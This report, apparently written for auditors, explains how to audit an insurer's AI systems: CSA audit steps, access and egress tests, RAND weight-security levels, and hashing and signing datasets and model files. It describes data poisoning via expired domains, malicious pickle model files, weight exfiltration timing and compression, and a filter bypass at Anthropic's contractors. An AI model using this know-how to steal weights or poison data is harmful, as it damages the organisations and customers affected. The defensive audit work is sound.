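NIST's drafts describe what an organisation should do but not how an auditor should check it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) provides those checks. The alliance, an industry association for cloud security, has a matrix that assigns duties to several roles, including cloud providers, application providers and customers. A model provider is an organisation that develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones. The insurer only partly fits that description because it does not distribute its model, but the steps on training and model files apply to it. The steps on keeping business customers' models separate mostly do not apply, and the insurer's auditors should record why they left them out.

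The control on secure development, AIS-04, shows how the guidelines work. It requires a secure process for planning, designing, building, testing, deploying and operating applications. The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors seven steps:

1. Interview the leaders of model development and the engineers about how they build security into training, validation and release.
2. Review the policies. They should name who is responsible, undergo review at least once a year, and cover matters such as threat modelling, open-source components, security testing and the notebooks in which data scientists write code.
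3. Obtain a complete inventory of the models that the organisation developed or changed during the audit period, and compare it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems.
4. Select a representative sample of models and inspect the records, including tests against attacks, privacy and bias assessments, vulnerability scans and repairs.
5. Verify that the process has controls for every stage, from training to decommissioning.
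6. Assess whether testing includes attacks specific to AI, bias and robustness, which ordinary security tests do not capture.
7. Verify that engineers sign model files, keep track of their versions and validate them before deployment.

The inventory in step 3 is the most valuable of these checks because a sample can only include models on the list. Suppose the insurer's registry lists 11 versions for the year, while the training logs show 16 completed runs. Of the five unregistered runs, engineers deleted the results of four, and the fifth produced a model that a pilot group of claims staff has used since May without anyone's approval. An auditor who sampled only from the registry would have missed that model and might have reported that every model tested had passed its security review. The comparison can still miss a model if an analyst trains it on a machine rented with a company credit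 card, though the rental charge should appear on the card statement.

The matrix has separate domains for data and models. The data security and privacy domain covers the familiar rules on classification, retention and deletion, and adds the origin of training data and protection against poisoning. The model security domain covers the training pipeline, scans of model files, integrity checks and resistance to attack.

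The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines also address these concerns in the logging domain, which lists events that monitoring should detect, including the removal of a model, attempts to extract its parameters, unauthorised fine-tuning and signs of data poisoning. Auditors must verify that the alarms "generate notifications" once activity crosses a threshold and that these alerts reach the responsible people. At the insurer, auditors would have to trigger the download alarm to check this.

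### Steps without numbers

Many steps in the AICM guidelines require the auditor to "verify" something without specifying how much evidence is enough. Step 4 of AIS-04 calls for a "representative sample" but gives no size, so one auditor could inspect two models and another 20, and both could say they had followed the guidelines. Where the Cloud Security Alliance does set a number, it is usually for how often to review something, most often at least once a year. Longer lists of checks do not help much either. The control on protecting logs has 16 document checks, two of which cover write-once storage.

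The Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to use professional judgement and adapt the procedures. This is a good approach to sample sizes, because no single number would suit every company. The insurer can inspect all 12 of its models, including the unapproved one, but a large technology company may have thousands.

An auditor relying on judgement can still choose too small a sample. If 5 percent of a large population is faulty, a random sample of 25 has about a 28 percent chance of missing every faulty item (0.95 to the power of 25). The auditor needs a sample of 59 to get that chance below 5 percent. Sampling is much worse at finding a single fault. Suppose 400 accounts can reach the insurer's model storage and one of them should not. A random sample of 25 will miss that account about 94 percent of the time, and a thief needs only that account to reach the stored models.

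Auditors should test every account that can read the model weights and treat a single unauthorised account as a failure. For the documents behind each training run, they can reasonably test a sample and tolerate some missing paperwork. They should write these decisions into the work program before testing, or they may be tempted to set the tolerance afterwards to match the number of exceptions they found.

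The objection is stronger when someone wants to compare organisations. Two companies could both report passing an AICM audit after very different amounts of testing, and a reader would need the sample sizes and thresholds to see the difference.

### The rewritten checklist

Some of the old lines below come from the IIA's 2022 guide, and others are common in general security audits. The evidence column lists what the insurer's auditors should request first.

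| Old line | What it misses in machine learning | New line | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CISO has standards and reviews for non-employee accounts | Training jobs and serving systems log in without a person, often with a shared password | Each job or service has its own identity, a named owner and access only to the data, models and machines it needs | Full export of service identities, with owners, permissions, last use and password changes |
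| Antivirus software protects sensitive resources | A model file can run code when a program opens it, and general antivirus tools may not understand its format | A scanner that can read the format checks every outside model before anyone opens it, and engineers use formats that cannot run code where possible | List of downloaded models, scanner log and permitted formats |
| Data loss prevention covers data that meets the CISO's criteria | These tools often search for text such as card numbers, which weights do not contain in readable form | Weights are in the same class as their training data, and limits on size and destination cover every copy | Classification record, list of all copies and rules for outgoing traffic |
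| Systems match their approved configuration | The servers can match while someone has changed a filter or the model's standing instructions | The baseline includes dataset version, filtering rules, training settings, model version and standing instructions | Approved record for one release, and an export of what is running |
| Managers assess the impact of changes before approving them | Nobody can reliably predict what retraining will do | The approver sees security and behaviour tests of the changed model | Test results and approvals, both with dates |
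| Teams scan for vulnerabilities on a schedule | A new model or pipeline can bring in new software between scans | Teams also scan at deployment and after significant changes, which a written rule defines | Release dates beside scan dates |
| Test systems are separate from live ones | Experiments may use real letters and produce weights worth stealing | Experimental systems with real data, or weights trained on it, get the same protection as live ones, and can connect only to approved addresses | Datasets and model files in each environment, approvals for copies and network rules |
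| Key applications send logs to the monitoring team | A log of logins does not reveal extraction by a customer with a valid account | Logs record requests, model version, settings and volume per account, and few people can read them | Sample of the logs, alert rules and list of readers |
| Security staff assess vendors before purchase | A company that hosts a model may control its weights, logs and updates | The contract assigns each control to one party, and the insurer keeps its own record of requests and answers | Contract, table of duties, notices of model changes and the insurer's own logs |
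| IT staff back up data and test the backups | The latest backup may contain a poisoned model | Backups include earlier validated models, clean datasets and settings | Record of a test in which staff restored an earlier model |

The line on experimental systems will probably meet the most resistance, because data scientists need real letters to find out whether a model works. The Cloud Security Alliance allows real data if the organisation sanitises it or protects it in some other way. Removing names does not always hide who wrote a letter, so the insurer will often have to protect the letters another way.

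The insurer could control its network more strictly. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend machines that engineers use once and discard, and a strict list of permitted connections that all pass through a monitored gateway. These measures are partly meant to contain the agents. The insurer's model is simpler, but the list of permitted connections would also hinder a thief trying to send the model's weights to an outside server.

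The insurer will have to write much of the criterion for logs itself. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may extend its general log guidance to events in a model's life and the origin of data. Until then, the insurer has to decide how much of each request to keep. Keeping the full text helps investigators recognise extraction, but creates a new store of customers' medical and financial details. The AICM steps on log access therefore matter more here than for an ordinary web server.

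The row on hosted models also applies, in part, to an insurer that runs its own model on rented machines. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a draft NIST publication, SP 800-239, that treats security in shared AI data centres as a joint responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners. The insurer is both a tenant and a model owner. The cloud company might patch the physical machines while the insurer patches the serving software, and auditors should look for tasks that each side thinks the other is doing.

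### Lines that need no change

Many checklist lines can stay as they are. Megas and colleagues write "standard cybersecurity practices apply" beside a large share of the outcomes for securing AI systems, including physical access to equipment, protection of data in transit, upkeep of hardware, and the process for handling vulnerability reports from outsiders. A server room lock works the same way whether the servers hold model weights or payroll records. The existing line on email filters can also stay, since a malicious attachment is just as dangerous when it arrives with a claim.

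Some commenters objected to the phrase because it could hide real differences, such as the theft of weights and attacks through prompts. NIST now prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". It maintains that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. That seems right, and the IIA's old test already covers the main weakness because it includes checking whether the organisation protects the keys. The AICM guidelines contain many pages on keys for weights and checkpoints (copies saved during training), but they mostly cover things that any good encryption audit would check, such as approved algorithms, restricted access and regular replacement.

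Megas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to poisoning in their entry on stored data, and write that the remedies remain encryption and backups. Those remedies help if an intruder tampers with letters in storage, but not against the fraud ring, whose letters are already poisoned when the insurer encrypts them. The encryption line can stay, but the checklist also needs a line on where each letter came from and who changed it.

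## Access, configuration and network records

Prevention controls leave records in the systems they protect, so auditors can test them without waiting for an attack. Auditors usually export two records that should match, such as the accounts that can open a folder and the accounts a manager approved, and investigate every difference. This works only if both records are complete, so auditors start by checking the list of models for gaps.

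### Two models outside the registry

The insurer has now registered the model that its pilot group was using without approval, which brings the registry to 12 models. The training logs that revealed this model came only from the insurer's main cloud account. When the auditors add the training jobs and deployment records from its other accounts, they count 14 models.

The fraud team trained one of the two missing models in its own account. The customer service team downloaded the other, an open-weight model, and deployed it unchanged, so it appears in the deployment records but not in any training log. An auditor who checked only one kind of record could have missed it.

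The insurer's file scanner, access reviews and backups all take their list of models from the registry, so they didn't cover these two models. An access test based on the registry would miss them too.

The list of cloud accounts can also have gaps, so the auditors can check it against the invoices that the finance department pays. They should find out what their own login allows them to see, because an export often leaves out anything the user has no permission to view, without warning.

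### What to compare

| Control | Record to export | What to compare it with | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions on letters and weights | Every account that can read, change or share each folder, including through groups | Approval records and the current staff list | Access without a current approval, or access for someone who has left |
| Service identities | Owner, permissions, password age and sign-ins for each identity | The job's actual needs, and the addresses of its machines | No owner, unneeded access, an overdue password change, or a sign-in from elsewhere |
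| Encryption keys | Accounts that can use each key or change its rules, and the date of its last replacement | Approved readers of the files, and the replacement schedule | An unapproved account that can decrypt, or an overdue replacement |
| Separation of training from production | Network rules and permissions that connect the two | The approved list of connections | Any connection that is not on the list |
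| Serving system | Settings of the running system | The approved settings for that release | An answer without a login, an unapproved public address, or an administrative page open to ordinary users |
| Patches | Software versions running on each machine | The date of each fix, and the insurer's deadline | An old version after the deadline, without an approved delay |

A folder's own settings rarely show everyone who can open it. At the insurer, the settings for the main weights folder list 30 accounts and three groups, and the groups' members bring the total to 400 accounts. The auditors need a list of all 400. They should also include any account that can edit the folder's permissions, because an administrator who cannot open the weights could grant themselves access in seconds. The list should also cover accounts that can change files, since someone who can write to the letters folder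 can poison the training data without seeing the weights.

A training job does much the same thing every time it runs, so misuse of its account is easier to spot than misuse of a person's. If the account signs in from an address outside the training machines, an engineer or an intruder is probably using its credentials. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a control against this, in which sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations even if the credentials are valid.

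The auditors should also ask which keys vendors hold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the company's models. Nobody took any weights, but the access path stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026.

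Encryption protects model weights from insiders only if the key and the file have separate permissions. Cloud storage commonly decrypts a file automatically for any account allowed to read it, and encryption then mainly protects against stolen disks. The auditors should look for administrators who control both the file and the key, since one stolen password would then be enough to steal the weights.

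Network diagrams are weak evidence that training is separated from production, because they show what the designers intended, and the actual rules may allow a route through a third network. The insurer could block all traffic between its training and serving networks and still connect both to the same file server. Permissions can also undo the separation. If the training job can write to the folder from which the serving system loads models, an intruder who controls the job can replace the model that customers use.

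The approved settings for the serving system are in a file in the code repository, but engineers can change a running system by hand, so the auditors should export the settings from the system itself. Some serving programs accept requests from anyone by default and rely on a gateway in front of them to check logins. Anyone who can reach such a server at its own address can bypass the login check, even if the gateway is set up correctly. The auditors can test for this by sending that address a harmless request without a login, once from the office network and once from outside; both requests should fail.

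Auditors should list every exemption in the settings, with its owner and expiry date. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a single setting that turned off the filters against biological misuse for all traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback contractors. It also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, which probably helps explain why the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

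Patch records can understate how long a team takes to fix a flaw. If the insurer scans once a quarter, a team might learn of a flaw 80 days after the fix came out, install the fix five days later, and report a repair time of five days. The auditors should count from the day the supplier published the fix. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests reviewing tickets, patch logs and change approvals, but a closed ticket does not prove that the new version is running. Engineers often package serving software with its own copies of the libraries it needs, so an update to the machine can leave an old library inside the package. A program may also keep running the old code until someone restarts it.

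### Sampling, or testing everything

Some tests involve more records than anyone can read, so auditors take a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of all the records are exceptions. If the population is large, the chance that *n* random records are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the exception rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

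An auditor who finds no exceptions in 25 records can report with 95 percent confidence that the exception rate is at most 11.3 percent. With 59 clean records, this upper bound falls to just below 5 percent, and with 299 to just below 1 percent.

A single exception among the 59 raises the bound to 7.8 percent. To allow for one exception and still report a rate below 5 percent, the auditors need a sample of 93. They cannot keep adding records until the result looks good, because the formula would no longer hold. The selection must also be random, because the 59 most recent approvals would provide little evidence of what happened in March.

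Auditors should use a script to test every record if the records are digital, the rule is a simple comparison, and one exception could expose the model weights. Records of which accounts can access the weights meet all three conditions. Sampling them would save little work, because an auditor would have to test 380 of 400 accounts for a 95 percent chance of finding a single bad one.

Sampling still makes sense for checks that require judgement. Suppose the insurer's managers approve 1,800 access requests a year. A script can check that every request has a date and that nobody approved their own request, but it cannot reliably judge whether the stated reason justifies the access. An auditor could read a random sample of 59 requests to assess the reasons.

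A script with a misspelled folder name may report no exceptions because it examined no records. Auditors can guard against this by adding an invented bad record to a copy of the data and checking that the script finds it. They should also compare the number of records the script processed with the number in the original system.

### How long a theft would take

An egress limit gives staff more time to notice a theft and stop it. The auditors calculate the transfer time by dividing the file's size by the permitted rate. The insurer's 140 GB of weights (1.12 trillion bits) would take about 19 minutes to transfer at 1 Gbit/s and about 31 hours at 10 Mbit/s.

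The auditors then compare this with staff response times, which they can take from past incident tickets, giving the most weight to the slowest. If a theft starts at 6 pm on Friday and nobody reads the alarms until 8 am on Monday, the thief has 62 hours, and a transfer at 10 Mbit/s will have finished by early Sunday. The insurer would need a limit below 5 Mbit/s, weekend staff, or a system that blocks suspicious transfers automatically.

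Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025 and described them as preliminary. It expects eventually to set rates so low that even an attacker who controlled much of its systems would struggle to extract the model weights before being detected. The company also reports that introducing the limits made it work out how data leaves its internal systems, which improved detection and response. The insurer could expect a similar benefit, since it must know its normal outbound traffic to set a sensible limit.

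Dividing the model's size by the transfer speed gives the longest time a theft at full speed could take, but a thief may have less data to move. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss of accuracy. At that ratio, the theft would take about two hours instead of 31. Some fine-tuning methods also store only the changes to the original model, in a much smaller file. Because the original is public, a thief would need only that file. A 1 GB file would take 13 minutes to transfer at 10 Mbit/s.

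The auditors also need to know where the limit applies. If each of ten serving machines may send 10 Mbit/s, a thief who controls all ten can take the full file in about three hours. A transfer from the insurer's cloud storage to someone else's may not pass through the insurer's gateway, so the limit would not slow it. Anthropic lists a separate control for such transfers that prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The insurer's auditors should list every route out of every place that holds a copy of the weights, including backups, and treat any route without a limit as an exception.

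A cap on total volume can be stricter than a cap on speed. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. Text takes up little space. If the insurer's model gives 50,000 answers a day at 4 kilobytes each, they total 200 MB, while a 10 Mbit/s connection can carry 108 GB a day. With a daily cap of 1 GB, there would be plenty of room for the answers, and stealing the full file would take 140 days.

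*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends requiring every message that leaves an inference server to match an incoming request. The auditors can test this rule by comparing a day's requests with that day's outgoing messages. The rule would not stop a thief who hides data inside ordinary answers, so the insurer would still need the cap.

### RAND's security levels and what followed

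How strict these limits should be depends on who might attack. The research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it and should stop a more capable kind of attacker:

1. SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random
2. SL2: professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort
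3. SL3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees
4. SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies
5. SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions

Under SL2, weights stay on servers and off staff laptops. SL3 adds central storage and requires several people to approve sensitive access, and SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on the output rate. SL2 may not be enough against a fraud ring, because RAND's threat model for that level leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks there. An insurer whose engineers share passwords should therefore look at the SL3 measures too.

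RAND says the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The insurer's auditors can use individual measures as criteria if management or the board agrees, but they should not report that the insurer "meets SL3". The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so a company could follow every measure and still train on poisoned letters.

Nothing has replaced all five levels, but the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, is turning the top one into a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, so it uses the same control codes as NIST's outline. Under SC-7(10), the control on exfiltration, it goes further than NIST by requiring a physical cap, based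 on the size of the model, on the data that can leave the area where the weights are. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives.

They do not give a rate, and they acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The insurer could adopt the cap, but its customers need to reach the model, so it could not adopt the rest of the design, which allows no connection to outside networks.

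In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND also extends its framework by proposing five similar levels for the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. Egress limits do little to protect them, since some of these ideas can be explained in a short conversation. An insurer that fine-tunes someone else's model probably has few such secrets.

### What AI developers publish

Anthropic's public risk report from February 2026 lists ten notable controls for protecting model weights. Besides the limits on egress, storage and network location, they include approval by a second employee for access to weights, a list of approved software for employee devices, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The auditors could propose several of these as criteria for the insurer's own systems.

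According to the report, the controls are meant to stop most non-state attackers, but not states with novel methods of attack or "sophisticated insiders". The company defines these insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. At the insurer, that definition would include the engineers who know the training job's password, so its auditors should not exclude insiders if they copy the controls.

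The August report again lists ten controls, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Keeping these details from attackers is reasonable, but readers can then learn only which controls Anthropic says it has, not where they fall short or how well they work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses RAND's scale. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once AI can do the work of the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The company does not promise to reach that level on its own, but it commits to keeping protections for its own models at least as strong as they are now.

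Anthropic's plans for isolated networks changed during 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May that they would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes, without matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. An auditor should not treat these public goals as evidence of working controls.

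### After the inspection

An export shows a system's settings at one moment. If an engineer at the insurer opened the serving system's administrative page to the internet on Tuesday for a repair and closed it on Wednesday, exports from Monday and Thursday would both show it closed. The auditors can find some of what the exports miss in the cloud provider's change history, which should show who changed the setting and when. They need to check that the history covers the whole audit period, because providers may keep it for only a few months by default.

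The records don't cover what happens after the audit. An engineer could open the same page the day after the auditors finish, so the report should give the dates its conclusions cover. The auditors can also recommend that management run the comparison scripts every day, so that a new exception comes to light within a day instead of at the next audit, provided someone reads the results.

Correct settings do not show that an attack would fail. The gateway might be configured with the right limit but not apply it to every kind of traffic, which is one reason SC-7(10) calls for regular exfiltration tests as well as preventive measures. An intruder might exploit a flaw in the serving software that has no patch yet, so the patch records would show nothing missing. An engineer with approved access could also copy the weights without causing an exception in any access test.

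## Tracing and verifying datasets and model files

Access records show who could have changed a claim letter or a weight file, but not whether anyone did. Auditors can check for changes without relying on an engineer's account by computing the file's hash, a short value derived from the file's contents that changes if they change. If the hash matches one recorded in March, the contents are the same as they were in March.

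### Hashing, signing and checking

SHA-256, the usual method, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Changing one comma in a letter gives a completely different result, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The insurer could protect a training dataset in five steps:

1. When a letter arrives, the collection software computes its hash and records it with the time and source.
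2. When engineers settle on a dataset version for training, a program hashes each cleaned letter and lists the file names and hashes in a fixed order.
3. The program hashes the list itself. This single value now represents all 10 million letters.
4. A signing program signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed this exact list.
5. Just before training, the job checks the signature, hashes every letter again and compares the results with the list. If a letter has changed, disappeared or been added, the job stops.

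The signature matters because an intruder who can replace a file can often replace a hash stored beside it. The signature gives no protection if the intruder can also use the signing key. Auditors should therefore find out whether the training job's service identity, whose password several engineers know, can also use that key.

The same steps work for model weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests one hash for a small model, one per file for a larger model, and separate hashes for portions of extremely large files. Separate hashes can be calculated in parallel. Even without parallel hashing, the insurer's 140 GB would take 2 minutes and 20 seconds at one gigabyte per second, so the time required is a weak reason to skip the check.

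CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before release. It also recommends checking the model after download and again immediately before a program loads it. Auditors can test the second check with three copies of a model in a test environment. They change one byte in the first, add an unlisted file to the second, and sign the third with the wrong key. The serving system should refuse to load any of them. The check fails as a preventive control if the system records a warning but still loads a copy.

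### What the signature covers

A model's weights come with settings, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model processes, and often a template that formats each conversation as input. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and the code around a model, which works when an organisation signs only the weights. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack. The insurer should also include its standing instructions in the bundle.

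The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry group, has a specification for signing bundles. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the bundle with its hash. One signature covers the whole list, and signing does not change the model files. Organisations can sign with a company certificate, a plain key, or a login through Sigstore, a public signing service.

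The specification also accepts self-signed certificates, so a valid signature may show only that somebody signed the model. The auditors should ask for the list of signers the insurer trusts and check that the loading program enforces it.

Some publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names Google's Kaggle as another model-sharing site that has integrated the specification. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, supported signed changes but had no stated policy on signing. These findings don't show how many users verify a signature before loading a model.

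If the developer of the insurer's original model did not sign it, the insurer can hash and sign its own copy on arrival. This protects the copy afterward, but not against changes made before the download.

### File formats that can run code

A hash also can't make a dangerous file safe to open. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call other functions. An attacker can add a call that downloads a program or copies passwords, and Python will run it while loading the model. The weights may still work afterwards, so the engineer may notice nothing.

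A file in Safetensors, a newer format, lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to execute. This protects against code hidden in the weight file, but not against poisoned weights, flaws in the loading program, or malicious code elsewhere in the download. For example, some models come with their own Python files, which the loading program runs if an engineer allows it.

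Sharing sites also differ in what they check. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Kaggle relies mainly on isolating its online workspaces and on standard formats, and does not publicly document any scanning for malicious pickle files. The isolation does not protect an engineer who downloads a model from Kaggle to a company machine.

The insurer can require its systems to load only Safetensors files. Auditors should test this rule by examining the contents of model files, since anyone can rename a pickle file. They should also search the loading code for options that permit outside code, and ask how engineers convert old files. Converting a pickle file usually means opening it, so engineers should do this on an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data. Scanning the file first helps, but scanners miss some malicious files.

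### Build records and bills of materials

A provenance record identifies the process and inputs used to make a model. For a fine-tuned model, the insurer would record the hashes of the original model, the dataset list and the finished weights, along with the code version, settings, software packages and time of the run. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to verify that the pipeline can link each model to the code that produced it before the model goes into use.

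The training platform should write this record automatically and sign it. An engineer who fills in a form a week later might enter dataset version 6 when the job read version 5. Even with a good record, auditors can recompute the hashes of the inputs and the finished model, but they can't easily confirm that those inputs produced that model, because repeating the training would take days and would probably give slightly different weights. They have to rely on the platform for that link, so they should check who can change the platform.

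An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets, software and licences. Public models often lack the information needed to complete one. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated these documents for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Only 39 percent of the documents named a dataset, and only 211 documents (0.2 percent) had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text.

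Some of the gaps may come from the software that generated the documents. Fields such as intended use were empty for all of the nearly 98,000 models, which is hard to believe of so many different model pages. But the sites' own labels also have gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1 percent of 1.9 million Hugging Face models declared their training datasets and 29.6 percent declared the model they were based on. The dataset rate is much lower than the 39 percent that Erfan and colleagues report, perhaps because that study left out models that hardly anyone downloads.

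A dataset's name is also weak evidence of its contents, since the publisher may have changed them several times. The insurer's auditors should look for a hash next to each name.

When a model's documents are missing, auditors may find some clues to its origin in the weights. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) applies two methods for detecting whether one model descends from another, one based on the weights and one on the model's behaviour. The insurer could use these methods on the model its customer service team downloaded but did not register. Identifying a likely parent would help the auditors find documentation, but only a matching hash would show that the file is an unaltered copy.

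### Tracing in both directions

Auditors can trace a model back to its data, or trace a letter forward to the models trained on it. They need to do both, because tracing back from a model won't find a letter that was lost before it reached the model.

Suppose the auditors start with the model that answers customers. They hash its file on a serving machine and find the same hash in the registry, which identifies the training run. The run's record contains the hashes of the original model and of dataset version 6. The list for version 6 has 10 million cleaned letters, each with a reference to the original scan, email or upload. The auditors recompute the hashes at every stage.

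The auditors also compare the totals. The collection software received 10.64 million letters, and the filtering logs record 610,000 removals. Version 6 should therefore have 10.03 million letters, but it has 10 million, which leaves 30,000 missing without explanation. Every hash in the dataset is still valid because the pipeline computed the hashes after those letters were lost.

Removing a claimant's name changes a letter's hash, so the pipeline must record the hashes of both the original and the cleaned version. Otherwise, an auditor can't use hashes to trace the letter through the filter. They could still compare the two versions by eye for a small sample, but not for 10 million letters.

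For the forward trace, the auditors take a letter from the post room's log, which the data pipeline does not control. They find the letter in dataset versions 4, 5 and 6, and the training records list five models trained on these versions. Two are answering requests, one is in a backup, and engineers have deleted the other two. The auditors then check the storage system's log for any other job that read these versions. The fraud team trained its model outside the registry, so that log may be the only record connecting the model to the dataset.

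If the insurer learns that a letter was forged, it will need the forward trace to decide which models to withdraw. It will also need the trace if a claimant has a legal right to have a letter deleted. Deletion changes the hash of the whole dataset, but the auditors can still verify the other 9,999,999 letters one by one and match the missing one to a deletion request.

### When a dataset is a list of links

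The insurer stores its own copies of letters, but many public datasets consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Publishers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The image at an address can change after the publisher lists it, especially if the domain name expires and someone else buys it.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of ten web-scale datasets an attacker could take over. For $1,000, the attacker could buy expired domains that hosted at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the images, depending on the dataset. Controlling 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, would have cost $60. Small shares like these can matter. In one test, replacing 1,000 images in a dataset of about 400 million made the model misclassify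 a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year its publisher spent collecting the addresses. To see whether people still downloaded the older datasets, the researchers bought several domains listed in each and logged the requests without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

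The researchers proposed that publishers list a SHA-256 hash of each image and that downloading software discard any image that doesn't match its hash. After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets added hashes, including four in the LAION series. The researchers also added hash checking as an option in the most popular downloading tool. However, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

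Hashes are useful only if someone checks them. Two older face-image datasets included hashes, but almost none of their download tools checked them. Checking can also reject harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A user who rejected every mismatch would lose 1.8 million images, most of them probably harmless.

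If the insurer's engineers want to add a public collection of, say, court judgments, the auditors should ask whether it contains the documents or only links to them. If it has only links and no hashes of the documents, the insurer can keep a copy of what it downloads so that later training runs at least use the same text.

### The 2025 guidance as a criterion

Auditors can take their criteria for these checks from *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published jointly in May 2025. The guidance cites the research on expired domains and recommends hashes for data that a dataset only links to. Auditors can also turn several of its other recommendations into tests.

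| Recommendation | Test at the insurer | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Record data changes in a signed ledger that allows only additions | Compare today's ledger with a copy the auditors kept from an earlier visit | An old entry that has changed or disappeared |
| Use hashes to detect changes in storage and transfer | Hash every letter in one dataset version | A letter that doesn't match the list |
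| Sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision | Match signatures on revisions to approved changes | An unsigned revision, or a signature from someone who has left |
| Store each lasting change as a new entry | Follow sampled letters from the original to the cleaned version | A cleaned letter that has overwritten its original |
| Stop training if the database fails its certificate check, then audit the database | Look for failed checks in the training logs | A run that continued after a failure |
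| Obtain assurances about the data behind an outside model | Read the developer's statement and compare its version number with the downloaded model | No statement, or one for another version |

The guidance does not bind a private insurer, and the insurer has to adapt some of it. The agencies want the person who made a revision to sign it, but at the insurer a filtering job revises millions of letters overnight. The job can sign under its own service identity if a named person has approved the filtering rules.

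The last row offers the least assurance. A developer that never looked for compromised material can still honestly certify that its data contained none that was known. Auditors should ask what the developer did to check. NSA also suggests that providers give evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

### A served model with the wrong hash

The insurer evaluated its claims model before release, and the evaluation report gives the hash of a 140 GB file. The auditors find that the model files on the serving machines all have the same hash, but it doesn't match the one in the report, and each file is only about 40 GB.

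The platform manager explains that engineers compressed the model so that it would run on fewer processors. They used quantization, a common technique that stores each weight in four or five bits instead of 16. Both quantization and tampering change a file's hash, so the auditors need evidence that this file came from the evaluated model.

The auditors ask for the conversion record, which should contain the hashes of the original and compressed files, the version and build settings of the conversion software, the type of processor, and the precision chosen for each part of the model. Some methods also use a calibration file, which records how important different weights are, and the insurer needs to keep the file itself as well as its hash. With these, the auditors can repeat the conversion and check whether they get the same compressed file.

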